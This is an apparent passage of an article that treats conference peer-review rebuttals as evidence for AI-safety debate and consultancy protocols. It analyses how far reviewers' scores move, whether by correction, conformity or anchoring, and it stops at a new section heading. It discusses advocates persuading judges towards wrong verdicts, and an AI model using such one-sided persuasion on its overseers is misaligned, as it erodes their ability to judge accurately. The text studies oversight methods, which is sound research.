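# What conference rebuttal data reveals about persuasion and correction in adversarial oversight

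## How a rebuttal works and how persuasion differs from correction

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. In computer science, conferences carry as much weight as journals. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual acceptance rate of the leading conferences at 15 to 25%. Many of these conferences let authors respond to their reviewers in writing before the decision, in what is called a rebuttal. Reviewers can then change their scores, so the conference has a record of each reviewer's opinion before and after the rebuttal.

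Those pairs of scores are also useful to AI safety researchers, who want to know how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Some of their proposals have AI systems argue a case in front of a human. Here, the advocate is the party that argues for a fixed conclusion, and the judge is the party that has to decide. A reviewer reading a rebuttal is a judge with little time, facing an advocate who knows the subject better and badly wants a particular verdict. Conferences have kept the scores from many thousands of these exchanges.

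### One conference cycle

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is a typical case. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition involved over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Authors submitted by 28 January, and reviewers had from 12 February to 12 March to write their reviews independently.

Under the ICML instructions, a reviewer gives every paper an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The scale has no neutral option, since a 3 is a weak reject and a 4 is a weak accept. This first rating is the initial score. Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics or other details. Reviewers also ask the authors questions, ideally three to five. ICML asks them to include only questions whose answers would probably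 change their evaluation, and to explain how.

The discussion with authors opened on 24 March. It had three turns of at most 5,000 characters each: the authors' rebuttal, a follow-up from the reviewer, and a follow-up from the authors. Reviewers had to acknowledge the rebuttal by 3 April, and until 12 April they conferred with the area chair, the senior reviewer who reads everything and recommends acceptance or rejection. Each reviewer then wrote a final justification explaining whether the rebuttal had met their main concerns, changed their evaluation or reinforced it. The reviewer's rating at this point is the final score. Authors heard the outcome on 30 April.

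Area chairs consider more than the average score, and ICML warns authors not to read the average as a direct sign of the decision. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the program chairs expect area chairs to weigh the reviews, the authors' response, the discussion and their own assessment. It is not unusual for one or more reviewers to have stopped responding by then. A changed score therefore matters most for a borderline paper, whose average is close to the level needed for acceptance. In 2026 ICLR encouraged area chairs to hold a video meeting with the reviewers of such papers.

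Rebuttal rules differ between conferences, and some of the differences affect what a score change means. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, allows authors 10,000 characters to reply to each review. They may report new results but may not submit a revised paper, and they cannot see the last phase of discussion. At ICLR, authors can revise the paper during the public discussion. A higher final score at ICLR may therefore mean that the reviewer has come to think better of the original paper, or that the paper has improved, in which case the initial score could have been right when the reviewer gave it.

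### What each side knows and wants

The authors ran the experiments, so they know which runs failed and which comparisons they left out, and they have a fair idea which parts of their reply are solid. The reviewer has a short paper (nine pages of main text at ICLR), an appendix that reviewers are not required to read, and whatever the authors choose to add.

Authors also have a large stake in the outcome because, as ICLR's program chairs point out, institutions use publication as a signal when they award jobs, tenure and grants. Reviewers have much less at stake. The position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) describes them as "uncompensated volunteers or conscripts", and conscription is now common. For its 2027 edition, ICLR requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. In 2026, ICLR could withhold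 the reviews of a late reviewer's own papers, or reject the papers of a reviewer who submitted placeholder text and ignored warnings. Program chairs can use rules like these to catch missing or empty reviews, but not wrong scores.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumes, without measuring it, that a proper review takes two hours. Reviewers for ISMIR, a smaller conference on music information retrieval, estimated an average of three hours in a 2021 survey. According to ICLR's (2026) retrospective, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for ICLR 2026, or about four each. At two to three hours per review, that is roughly eight to twelve hours of work before the rebuttals arrive. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language processing, tells reviewers to set aside "some time" to check the response but doesn't suggest how much.

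### Debate, consultancy and the rebuttal between them

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for instance the one that said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss, so each system learns to do whatever wins over the judge. The proposal rests on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the best way to win. Irving and colleagues said that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

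Their everyday example is a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's recommendation would have chosen Bali without considering passports, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska without knowing that the passport could be expedited.

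A mathematical example shows how little the judge may need to do. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again and Bob again picks the false part, until they disagree about a single number. The judge can test that number, and so catch a lie about an exponentially large count without doing the count.

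Irving and colleagues state the general point in terms of complexity theory. Let $H$ be a judge who can do only a modest (polynomial) amount of computation. With one advocate, the judge can settle any question $q$ that comes down to whether some argument $x$ passes the check $H(q,x)$. These questions form the class NP. With an opponent, the judge can settle whether there is an $x$ such that the check $H(q,x,y)$ passes for every reply $y$. If the two sides alternate for polynomially many turns, perfect play settles every question in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger than NP. The result assumes ideal players and a judge who never misapplies the check, so it is an analogy for human judging, not a guarantee.

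Later work has relaxed parts of the original scheme. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) observed that the honest side might need to simulate an exponential number of steps, and introduced protocols in which it needs only a polynomial number. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) dropped the 2018 version's rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses.

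Michael and colleagues also established the usual baseline for comparison, consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer and no opponent replies. The judge has to find any flaws in the argument without help. In the version that Carro, Mester and colleagues ran for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the consultant tries to convince the judge of an assigned answer, and the judge asks questions. The researchers ran each question twice, with the consultant defending the true statement in one run and the false statement in the other.

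A rebuttal lies somewhere between the two schemes. It is more adversarial than consultancy because the reviewer, and usually two or three others, have already read the paper and raised objections, so the authors have to answer specific complaints rather than just make their best case. But once they have replied, nobody has the job of answering them. In the holiday example, the reviewer would hear about the passport but might never hear about the expedited service. ICML's reviewer follow-up partly fills this gap, but the reviewer, who is also the judge, has to write it in the time left over from other papers, and the authors get the next turn.

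Carro and colleagues' consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time by design, whereas authors always argue for acceptance. Authors therefore have every reason to correct a reviewer who has underrated a good paper, but when a reviewer has overrated a flawed one, nobody will point out the mistake unless another reviewer does.

### Persuasion, correction and discernment

Persuasion is any movement of the judge towards the advocate's position, whether or not that position is right. Correction is movement from a wrong judgment to a right one. Discernment is how often a judge moves when the advocate is right, minus how often the judge moves when the advocate is wrong. Judges who always move and judges who never move both have a discernment of zero.

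Suppose judges make 100 yes-or-no judgments, 50 of them wrong, and an advocate argues for the opposite verdict each time. The judges then change 24 of their judgments. Here are two ways that could happen.

| | Wrong judgments that changed | Right judgments that changed | Right at the end | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 20 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 66 of 100 | 40% − 8% = 32 points |
| Second case | 12 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 100 | 24% − 24% = 0 |

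In the first case, accuracy rises from 50% to 66%. In the second, it stays at 50%, and the arguing only changes which judgments are wrong. Because 24% of judgments change in both cases, that figure alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

Even good discernment doesn't guarantee an improvement. Let $a$ be the share of judgments that are right at the start, $c$ the share of wrong judgments that the advocate overturns, and $m$ the share of right judgments that the advocate overturns. Accuracy then changes by

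$$(1-a)\,c - a\,m.$$

With the first case's rates, $c = 0.40$ and $m = 0.08$, a judge who starts at 50% accuracy gains 16 percentage points. A judge who starts at 90% loses about 3, because there are many more right judgments to spoil than wrong ones to fix. The break-even starting accuracy is $c/(c+m)$, here about 83%. The value of hearing an advocate therefore depends on the judge's starting accuracy, which nobody knows for conference reviewers.

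Real scores are on a scale, so correction means ending up closer to the score the paper deserves. A reviewer who goes from 3 to 5 on a paper that deserves a 4 is as far off as before.

Arguments about whether rebuttals are worthwhile often skip all this and go straight to how many scores change. Liu and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2016, where 1,193 of 12,154 reviews, just under 10%, changed score. They also quote a program chair of another conference who found the rebuttal phase "useless, except insofar as it can be cathartic to authors". That may be true, but 10% is too low only if clearly more than 10% of the scores were wrong in a way that a rebuttal could correct.

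Reviewers sometimes change their scores for reasons other than the rebuttal. Dershowitz and Verma, in *Rebutting Rebuttals*, list several: rereading the paper, seeing the other reviews for the first time, seeing reviews that arrived late, or hearing about a procedural problem. They found that reviewers also changed scores on papers that had no rebuttal.

One possible explanation is conformity, which means changing a judgment to match other judges by more than their opinions are worth as evidence. A reviewer who lowers a score to avoid being the odd one out is conforming, but in the data this looks much the same as learning from a colleague who found a gap in the proof. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment in which 47% of reviewers updated their scores after seeing those of other reviewers, who were fictitious. Many reviewers changed their scores without anyone arguing for it, but the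 experiment doesn't settle how much of this was unreasonable, since the participants had no way of knowing that the other scores were worthless.

Reviewers can also leave scores unchanged for bad reasons. One is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from one's first judgment when new evidence arrives. Another is selective engagement, which means replying only to some rebuttals or only to some of the disputed points. An unchanged score doesn't show whether the reviewer was anchored, never opened the rebuttal, or read it carefully and correctly decided that it was weak.

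### The missing true score

Counting corrections requires knowing which judgments were wrong. Researchers know this in a debate experiment because they choose questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, and asked each judge to choose between them before seeing any argument and again afterwards. They could then count moves towards the truth separately from moves away from it.

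Papers have no answer key, so researchers have had to find substitutes. ICLR's program chairs distinguish between a paper's correctness and its significance, both of which reviewers assess. Correctness is "mostly objective", but checking it can take a huge amount of work. Significance is "entirely subjective", a matter of a research community's collective taste, and a paper's true impact often becomes visible only years later. A single score combines the two.

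Liu and colleagues used a control group to test whether reviewers stay anchored to their first scores. Some participants scored a flawed version of a paper, then saw the corrected version and could revise their scores, while the control group saw only the corrected version. If the revised scores fall short of the control group's, the first group has adjusted too little. The researchers had to invent both the paper and the conference to run this comparison. When a reviewer barely reacts to a real rebuttal, an observer can't tell whether the reviewer is anchored, finds the reply weak, or is penalizing the authors for the original mistake. The control group avoids this problem. Fresh reviewers' scores are the right baseline for measuring anchoring, but the comparison doesn't show that those scores are correct.

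Another substitute is the author's private ranking. Someone who submits several papers to the same conference can confidentially rank them by quality, and has little reason to misreport the ranking if it doesn't affect decisions. Final scores that fit the ranking better than the initial scores did would then be evidence of correction. However, authors can favor a weaker paper, and the ranking compares only papers that share an author. Authors may also argue harder for the papers they think are better, in which case persuasion alone would move the final scores towards their ranking.

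The last is a second committee. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review a sample of its submissions. Each time, only about half of the papers that one committee accepted also got past the other. Arbuzov and colleagues note that if each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, about a quarter of their lists would still have matched, so the real committees did better than chance, but not enormously better. If final scores predicted a second committee's verdict better than initial scores did, that would count in favour of rebuttals. But two committees can share a taste and both be wrong, and Arbuzov and colleagues say that these experiments measured how far reviewers agreed, not whether they were right. If the same authors reply to both committees, a smooth but empty rebuttal might win over both and increase their agreement.

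## ICLR 2024 and 2025: how far scores move and what predicts it

Most of the evidence on score changes comes from ICLR, because it publishes the reviews and discussions of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. These appear on OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviewing. But when a reviewer changes a score, OpenReview shows only the new one, so reviews downloaded after the decision contain only the final scores.

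### Recovering the initial scores

Researchers get around this by copying the site twice. For ICLR 2022, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?*, crawled the site on 10 November 2021, the day after the reviews came out, and again the following March, after the decisions. Yang, Wei and Pei (2025), in *Paper Copilot*, describe scheduled scripts that fetch ICLR's reviews and store a timestamped copy each time. For conferences that keep their reviews private, such as ICML, they ask authors to send in their own before-and-after scores, and the authors who volunteer may not be typical.

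*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) is the largest analysis of these copies. It covers 26,878 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 46,353 from ICLR 2025 that have both initial and final scores. Technical problems left fewer than 5% of the papers without initial scores.

Comparing two copies of the scores shows that a score changed, but not why. Under the ICLR 2025 timetable, authors and reviewers could talk from 12 to 26 November 2024, and reviewers then conferred with area chairs until 10 December. A reviewer could therefore change a score some time after the authors' last comment.

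### How far scores moved

ICLR reviewers in 2024 and 2025 could give only six scores: 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. A 5 meant the reviewer rated the paper just below the acceptance threshold, and a 6 just above it.

| | ICLR 2022 | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with both scores | 12,863 | 26,878 | 46,353 |
| Score rose | 18% | 17% | 23% |
| Score fell | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Score stayed the same | 81% | 81% | 75% |
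| Average paper score | 4.92 → 5.22 | 4.86 → 5.14 | 4.78 → 5.15 |

In 2025, score increases outnumbered decreases by about 17 to 1. The most common changes, in order, were from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5, and reviewers who raised their scores moved from an average of 4.64 to 6.34. That jump looks large partly because the scale has no 4 or 7. A reviewer who comes to think slightly better of a paper has to raise the score a whole step or leave it unchanged, so the three quarters of scores that didn't change may hide many small changes of mind.

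Most papers had four reviews, and one changed score is enough to move a paper's average. About half of the 2025 papers ended with a higher average than they started with. ICLR accepted 56% of those papers, compared with 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. The papers that rose had also started higher, at 5.21 compared with 4.30, so the rebuttals may not explain the difference in acceptance. Dershowitz and Verma, in *Rebutting Rebuttals*, objected when an earlier study credited rebuttals on the same grounds, using data from another conference. Reviewers often adjust their scores to fit the decision they expect, so a likely acceptance can cause a rise in score as well as result from one.

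Kargaran and colleagues ranked the papers by average score before and after the rebuttals, because a equal rise in every score would leave the ranking unchanged. ICLR accepted about 31% of submissions in each year, and nearly 20% of the papers that began in the top 30% had fallen out of it by the end. More than 40% of the papers that began in the top 5% fell out of that group, perhaps because authors who already felt sure of acceptance had little reason to push for higher scores. For the top 50%, the share was about 10%.

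For 2025, this means that nearly 700 papers, about 6% of all submissions, fell out of the top 30% and as many took their places. Not all of them will have received a different decision, since area chairs don't simply accept the top 30%. Averages of four coarse scores also produce many ties, so one changed score can move a paper past hundreds of others. The 20% shows how much the rebuttal period can affect outcomes, but it isn't evidence that better papers gained, because the ranking would also have shifted if reviewers had changed the same number of scores at random.

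A paper's rank matters more when area chairs follow the scores closely. Yang and colleagues measured how closely they do with "decision entropy", which is high when papers with the same average score receive different decisions (rejection, poster, spotlight or oral presentation) and zero when the average determines the decision. At ICLR, decision entropy had tended to grow with the number of submissions, but in 2025, with a record 11,672 submissions, it fell below the trend. Yang and colleagues infer that area chairs under pressure relied more on the average, which would mean that each changed score had more effect on decisions.

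### Smaller effects at other conferences

The program chairs of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, made a similar count five years earlier. CHI 2020's *The effect of rebuttals* covers 2,275 papers with rebuttals, scored from 1 to 5. Their mean score rose from 2.63 to 2.79. The average didn't change for 41% of the papers, and only 183 moved by half a point or more, 146 of them upwards. No paper with a final average below 2.50 was accepted, and only 11 that started below 2.50 got in. The rebuttals totaled nearly 1.8 million words, and the chairs wondered whether they were worth the effort.

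Dershowitz and Verma tried to count the papers accepted because of a rebuttal. They called a rebuttal effective if the paper was accepted, the original reviewers' average score rose by at least 0.1, none of those reviewers lowered a score, no above-average late review arrived, and at least one reviewer's score moved away from the initial average. At the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), 24 of 1,545 submissions met these conditions. Eight or nine of them would probably have been accepted anyway, which leaves about 1%. The same method gave 3.7% for CHI 2020.

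The last condition is questionable. It removed 64 of the 100 accepted ACL papers whose scores had risen after a rebuttal, on the grounds that their reviewers were only building consensus. But if one reviewer misreads a good paper and scores it much lower than the others do, a rebuttal that corrects the misreading will also move that score towards the average, and the method won't count it. Because the method excludes many of the cases that rebuttals are meant to fix, its 1% estimate may be well below the real figure. The 6% estimate for ICLR is too high, because it includes every paper that entered the top 30%, whatever the reason.

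ACL 2018 also differed from ICLR in that reviewers lowered about as many scores as they raised (248 and 245), and the average barely moved. Reviewers of papers without a rebuttal changed 8% of their scores, compared with 13% across the conference, and Dershowitz and Verma concluded that roughly half of all changes were unrelated to rebuttals.

Scores changed more often in more recent data from the same field. Lu (2026), in *From peer review nuances to best practices*, examined 3,006 reviews from EMNLP 2025, another large conference on language processing, and found that 29.7% changed score, up or down. That is a larger share than at ICLR, but most of the changes were exactly half a point, a step that ICLR's scale doesn't offer. About two thirds of those half-point changes crossed a boundary between recommendation tiers, so they could matter despite their size.

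### Which reviewers raise their scores

Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, label the exchanges for a sample of 4,000 papers to see what separates reviewers who change their scores from those who don't. For each criticism, the model recorded whether the authors answered it, whether they agreed with it, and how they argued. The two broad strategies were evidence-backed clarification (such as new experiments, further analysis, citations or technical details) and vague defense (such as repeating a claim, avoiding the point or promising unspecified improvements).

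They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression. It gives each outcome $k$ (the score rises, falls or stays the same) a weight that depends on features $x_j$ of the review and the reply, and it converts the weights into probabilities:

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{\,b_k+\sum_j w_{kj}x_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{\,b_l+\sum_j w_{lj}x_j}}.$$

Kargaran and colleagues first put the features on a common scale, so the coefficients $w_{kj}$ are roughly comparable. A coefficient of 0.55 for a rise means that one more unit of the feature multiplies the weight of a rise by $e^{0.55}$, or about 1.7. The table gives the average over ten runs, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

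| Feature | Coefficient for a rise | Coefficient for a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own initial score | −1.01 (0.03) | 0.92 (0.04) |
| Other reviewers' mean initial score | 0.55 (0.01) | −0.56 (0.03) |
| Reviewer's initial score for contribution | 0.28 (0.01) | −0.27 (0.02) |
| Reviewer engagement (number of messages) | 0.20 (0.02) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Reviewer's confidence | −0.13 (0.01) | 0.12 (0.02) |
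| Evidence-backed clarification | 0.23 (0.10) | −0.03 (0.12) |
| Vague defense | −0.29 (0.15) | 0.03 (0.17) |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | 0.19 (0.09) | −0.05 (0.10) |
| Method details | −0.15 (0.06) | 0.01 (0.07) |

The two strongest predictors of a score increase, a low initial score and higher scores from the other reviewers, were both set before the rebuttal. This pattern is consistent with conformity, as is the 9 to 10% drop in disagreement between reviewers after the rebuttals. But it could also have simpler causes. Low scores have more room to rise, and there may be regression to the mean. If a score is low partly by chance, say because a hurried reviewer missed a paragraph, a second look will tend to raise it whatever the authors write.

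As expected, evidence in the authors' replies is associated with score increases, and vague defense with unchanged scores. These estimates are much less certain, though. The coefficient for vague defense is less than two standard deviations from zero, while the one for the reviewer's own score is more than thirty. These standard deviations measure the spread between runs, so they also leave out errors in GPT-4o's labels. The researchers chose the prompt that best matched human labels on ten papers, and even on those papers the agreement was 81%.

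Two rows seem to contradict the main finding. Bare agreement or disagreement (saying only "we agree" or "we disagree") is a kind of vague defense, yet it goes with score rises. Giving method details is a kind of evidence-backed clarification, yet it goes with unchanged scores. One possible reason is that the model contains both the broad categories and their subcategories. A reply that only says "we agree" counts under both headings, so the positive coefficient for bare agreement may just mean that it does less harm than other vague replies. Another is that conceding a point works well at a conference where authors can then fix the paper. The errors are so wide that these results give little support for advising authors on particular tactics.

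Huang and colleagues had used a simpler method to compare tactics at ICLR 2022, grouping replies by a measurable property and comparing how often scores rose in each group. Scores rose for 36% of the longest third of replies and 9% of the shortest third. They rose for 34% of the third with the most polite phrases and 14% of the third with the fewest. Scores also rose more often for replies that cited references than for those that didn't (28% against 19%), and for replies that mentioned another reviewer than for those that didn't (29% against 21%).

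Some of these gaps probably reflect reverse causation. Authors write more to a reviewer who is writing back, and an author who thanks a reviewer for raising a score adds a polite message to the count. Longer replies also have room for more polite phrases, so the politeness result may just reflect length. When Huang and colleagues trained models to predict which scores would rise, the text of the review and reply was the least useful input, and the scores from the reviewer and the other reviewers were the most useful.

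Kargaran and colleagues say their results are correlational, not causal. In *How Effective is Your Rebuttal?*, Li, Aldarmaki and colleagues (2025) try to infer causes from ICLR data. They use reviewers' subscores to guide a statistical model that estimates hidden factors behind the ratings, and they prove that the model can identify those factors under certain assumptions. Rebuttal quality was not randomly assigned, so their causal conclusions depend on those assumptions.

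### Predicting the change from the first review

The initial scores predict a lot, and the text of the reviews might predict more. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues tested this in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* (2026), using 73,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They removed the score from each review and had Gemini Flash 3.0, a Google model, guess it from the text alone. They call the difference between the guess and the real score the text-score offset. For example, if a reviewer praises a paper's originality, raises two small questions and gives it a 5, the model might guess 6 or 8 because the text is more favorable than the score.

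Scores later rose for 31.9% of reviews whose text was more positive than the score, compared with 8.3% of reviews whose text was more negative. Before any author had replied, a reader could therefore have made a fair guess at which reviewers would raise their scores.

Part of this gap may be arithmetic. A model that guessed 5 for every review, whatever the text said, would guess too high for every review that gave a 3 and too low for every review that gave an 8. Because low scores rise more often than high ones anyway, even this model would appear to predict the changes. Comparing only reviews with the same initial score would remove the problem, but the two headline percentages alone don't.

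The method also requires the review as it stood before the rebuttal. Some reviewers rewrite their text when they change their score and others don't, so Lu warns researchers to check which version they have. If some of the texts date from after the discussion, a warm text might result from the reviewer's change of mind.

Louis and colleagues then measured how much the exchange with the authors adds to what the initial review already predicts. They report this as AUC, short for area under the curve. Take at random one review whose score rose and one whose score didn't. AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher prediction to the one that rose:

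$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big(f(\text{rose})>f(\text{did not rise})\big).$$

Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. On 6,705 reviews where the two sides had engaged with each other, a model that used only the initial review reached 0.747, which means it put about 747 of every 1,000 pairs in the right order. Adding the exchange raised this to 0.804, or about 57 more pairs.

That is a real gain, but about four fifths of the improvement over guessing came from information available before the rebuttal. Rebuttals could still cause more than a fifth of the movement, because AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. If nearly every author wrote an equally good reply, the replies would predict nothing even if they caused every rise. The exchange also includes what the reviewer wrote back. A reviewer who writes "my main concern remains" has more or less announced the score, so the authors'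 arguments may have had little to do with some of the 57 pairs.

Louis and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, draw up 44 features to describe the exchanges, such as ways of answering or failing to answer a criticism. Gemini then labeled the exchanges without knowing what had happened to the scores. Testing 44 features at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives by chance, so the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. They also required each result to hold up with a different model and in a year they had set aside. Of the 44 features, 23 passed.

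Most of the features that held up describe how rebuttals fail, so we know more about what doesn't persuade reviewers than about what does. Kargaran and colleagues' weaker results fit this pattern, since vague defense had the largest coefficient of any strategy. This is mildly good news about reviewers as judges, because even a minimally discerning judge has to resist empty answers. It is harder to resist a reply that is specific, complete and wrong, and neither study identified replies of that kind.

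### Why ICLR scores drift upward

Persuasion may explain why rises outnumbered falls 17 to 1, since authors argue only for higher scores. Huang and colleagues' data from ICLR 2022 seem to support this. Only 2.8% of scores rose where the authors sent no reply, and the totals imply that about 23% rose where they did, although authors who stay silent have often given up on a hopeless paper, so the two groups differed from the start. Some rises may also have come too early for a rebuttal to have caused them. Kargaran and colleagues report that many changes, mostly increases, are timestamped within an hour of the reviews' release.

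One-sided argument also can't fully explain the ICLR scores, because authors at ACL 2018 argued just as one-sidedly and their scores fell as often as they rose. ICLR posts its reviews publicly and ACL 2018 did not, so Huang and colleagues suspect that ICLR reviewers may be more reluctant to end on a harsh score. They call this speculation, and the two conferences differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test it.

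One of those differences is that ICLR lets authors revise their papers (until 27 November 2024 for the 2025 conference), so some of the score increases must reflect real improvements. Lu's study gives a rough idea of how much revision might raise scores. Four AI models scored the original and final versions of EMNLP 2025 papers, with the authors' names removed. The two larger models scored the final versions higher, by 0.12 and 0.07 points on a five-point scale, while the two smaller models' scores showed no clear difference. Those gains are modest, given that the authors had longer to revise than the two weeks ICLR allows. However, running exactly the experiment a reviewer requested might raise that reviewer's score more than it would raise a model's.

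The remaining possibility is that many reviewers were already inclined to go higher. A reviewer who has questions may start with a cautious score, planning to raise it if the answers are acceptable. Louis and colleagues' offset seems to reflect this, if it holds up against the objections above. ICLR reviewers also score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, but in Kargaran and colleagues' data, 72% of those who raised their overall rating in 2025 changed nothing else on the form. If a rebuttal had convinced them that a method was sound, they might have been expected to raise the soundness score too. Perhaps they just didn't bother to update it, but the pattern also fits reviewers who had initially held back a point or two.

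Lu's results hint at something similar. Four models predicted EMNLP scores from the text of the reviews, and three of them came closer to the final score than to the initial one. The fourth, which was the best at predicting initial scores, showed the opposite pattern. Lu treats the other three models' results as a warning about mismatched data, but they are also what we would expect if some reviewers wrote their real opinion in the original review and later changed their score to match it.

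If reviewers do plan to raise their scores unless the reply disappoints them, any competent reply would get the increase, which would explain why the replies with a clear effect in the data are mostly bad ones. Some of these increases would be corrections, because the first score was lower than the reviewer's own considered opinion. But the authors would deserve little credit for them, and the reviewer's only safeguard would be to notice a poor reply. That safeguard works to the extent that flawed papers lead to poor replies, and authors who wrote a flawed paper may still be able to write a good reply.

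## ACL 2018 and ICML 2020: do reviewers follow the author or one another?

ICLR reviewers were more likely to raise a score when the other reviewers had rated the paper highly. If that is because reviewers follow one another, authors deserve less credit for the changes, and we can learn less about advocates from the scores than it seems. It is hard to tell from ordinary conference records, because reviewers usually get to read the rebuttal and the other reviews at about the same time.

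### Predicting score changes at ACL 2018

Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019), in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, tried to separate the influence of the authors' reply from that of the other reviewers at ACL 2018. Typically three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 6 without seeing one another's reviews. After the authors replied, the reviewers could read the reply and the other reviews, and discuss the paper. Each paper also had an area chair, whose duties included leading that discussion (ACL 2018, 2018). A final score therefore reflects everything in this period, including any nudge from the area chair.

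The score changed in only 493 of the 3,870 reviews that had both an initial and a final score, and about half of those changes were increases. The raised scores went from an average of 2.65 to 3.76 and the lowered ones from 4.17 to 3.04, while the overall average stayed at 3.17. ACL accepted about half of the papers for which a reviewer raised a score, and 7% of those for which a reviewer lowered one.

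Gao and colleagues then trained a multinomial logistic regression to predict whether each score would rise, fall or stay the same. They used about 790 reviews of papers that had an author response and at least three reviews available for research. Only 80 of these scores rose, and only 60 fell. Kargaran and colleagues later applied the same method to ICLR.

Some of the model's inputs came from the reviewers' scores. The rest measured the reply's length, how closely its wording matched the review, and how specific, polite and convincing its sentences were. The last three measures came from existing language tools developed on other kinds of text, such as news articles and arguments from web debate forums.

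A model that always predicted "no change" would be right 82% of the time, so plain accuracy is a poor measure here. Gao and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For each outcome $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and recall $R_k$ is the share of real cases that the model found. Macro-F1 combines the two for each outcome and averages over the three outcomes:

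$$\text{macro-}F_1=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k}\frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k}.$$

Always predicting "no change" earns about 0.90 for that outcome and nothing for the other two, which averages to 0.301.

| Information given to the model | All papers | Borderline papers |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "no change") | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| The reply only | 0.336 | 0.343 |
| Scores only | 0.526 | 0.495 |
| Scores and the reply | 0.540 | 0.522 |

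The reply alone barely helped the model, and adding it to the scores improved the result by 0.014. Gao and colleagues found these gains statistically significant. But the model had only 140 changed scores to learn from, and each figure is an average over 5,000 reshufflings of the same reviews, so a gain this small might not hold at another conference.

The gap between the other reviewers' average score and the reviewer's own had the largest weight in the model, at 1.044 for a rise in score and −1.265 for a fall, so reviewers tended to move toward the others' average. For a rise, no feature of the author's reply had a weight above 0.2.

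The gap between the other reviewers' average score and a reviewer's own score can be large because the others scored high or because this reviewer scored low. When Kargaran and colleagues analyzed the two scores separately for ICLR, the reviewer's own score counted for nearly twice as much as the others' average. So some of the effect that Gao and colleagues attribute to "peer pressure" is probably regression to the mean.

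The reply mattered more on borderline papers (those with an average initial score between 3 and 4.5). Adding it improved the prediction by 0.027, about twice the gain for all papers. For predicting a score increase, the weight on the gap fell to 0.855, while the weights on specificity (0.293), the least convincing sentence (0.224) and similarity to the review (0.214) all exceeded 0.2. Gao and colleagues suggest that reviewers read a reply more closely when it could change the decision, which would be a sensible way for a judge to use limited time.

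Gao and colleagues regard any effect of politeness on scores as a weakness of the rebuttal stage, since manners have nothing to do with the quality of the work. Polite replies made reviewers less likely to lower their scores, but at least politeness seemed to do little to raise them.

### What the ACL model could not measure

The model may understate the author's influence because its measures of the reply were crude. When Gao and colleagues asked three experienced annotators which of two sentences was more convincing, the annotators agreed only 64% of the time. None of the features recorded whether the reply was correct or resolved the objection behind the low score, so the model could find little effect from rebuttals even if reviewers responded closely to their content.

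The researchers also rated replies to about 300 specific criticisms by hand and found differences that the automatic measures would mostly miss. In weak replies, authors were usually polite and conceded the point but didn't explain what they would do about it. In strong replies, they gave line numbers and figures and often disagreed with the reviewer. Authors also tended to cite particular lines and tables in the paper when replying to reviewers who raised their scores, but not when replying to those who lowered them.

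Consent is another weakness. ACL asked reviewers and authors to let researchers use their texts, and 85% of reviewers agreed but only 31% of authors did. That left 1,227 replies from 499 papers. The counts of rises and falls in scores are fairly complete because they depend on the reviewers' consent, but the comparison between scores and replies depends on the authors' consent and is much less reliable.

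Scores rose for 8.1% of the reviews with a shared reply, compared with 6.3% of all reviews, so the sample leans slightly towards successful authors. The missing replies could matter more, because authors who wrote something angry or empty may have been less willing to share it. If the worst replies are missing, the rest vary less in quality, and quality will seem to matter less than it did.

### When moving towards the others is rational

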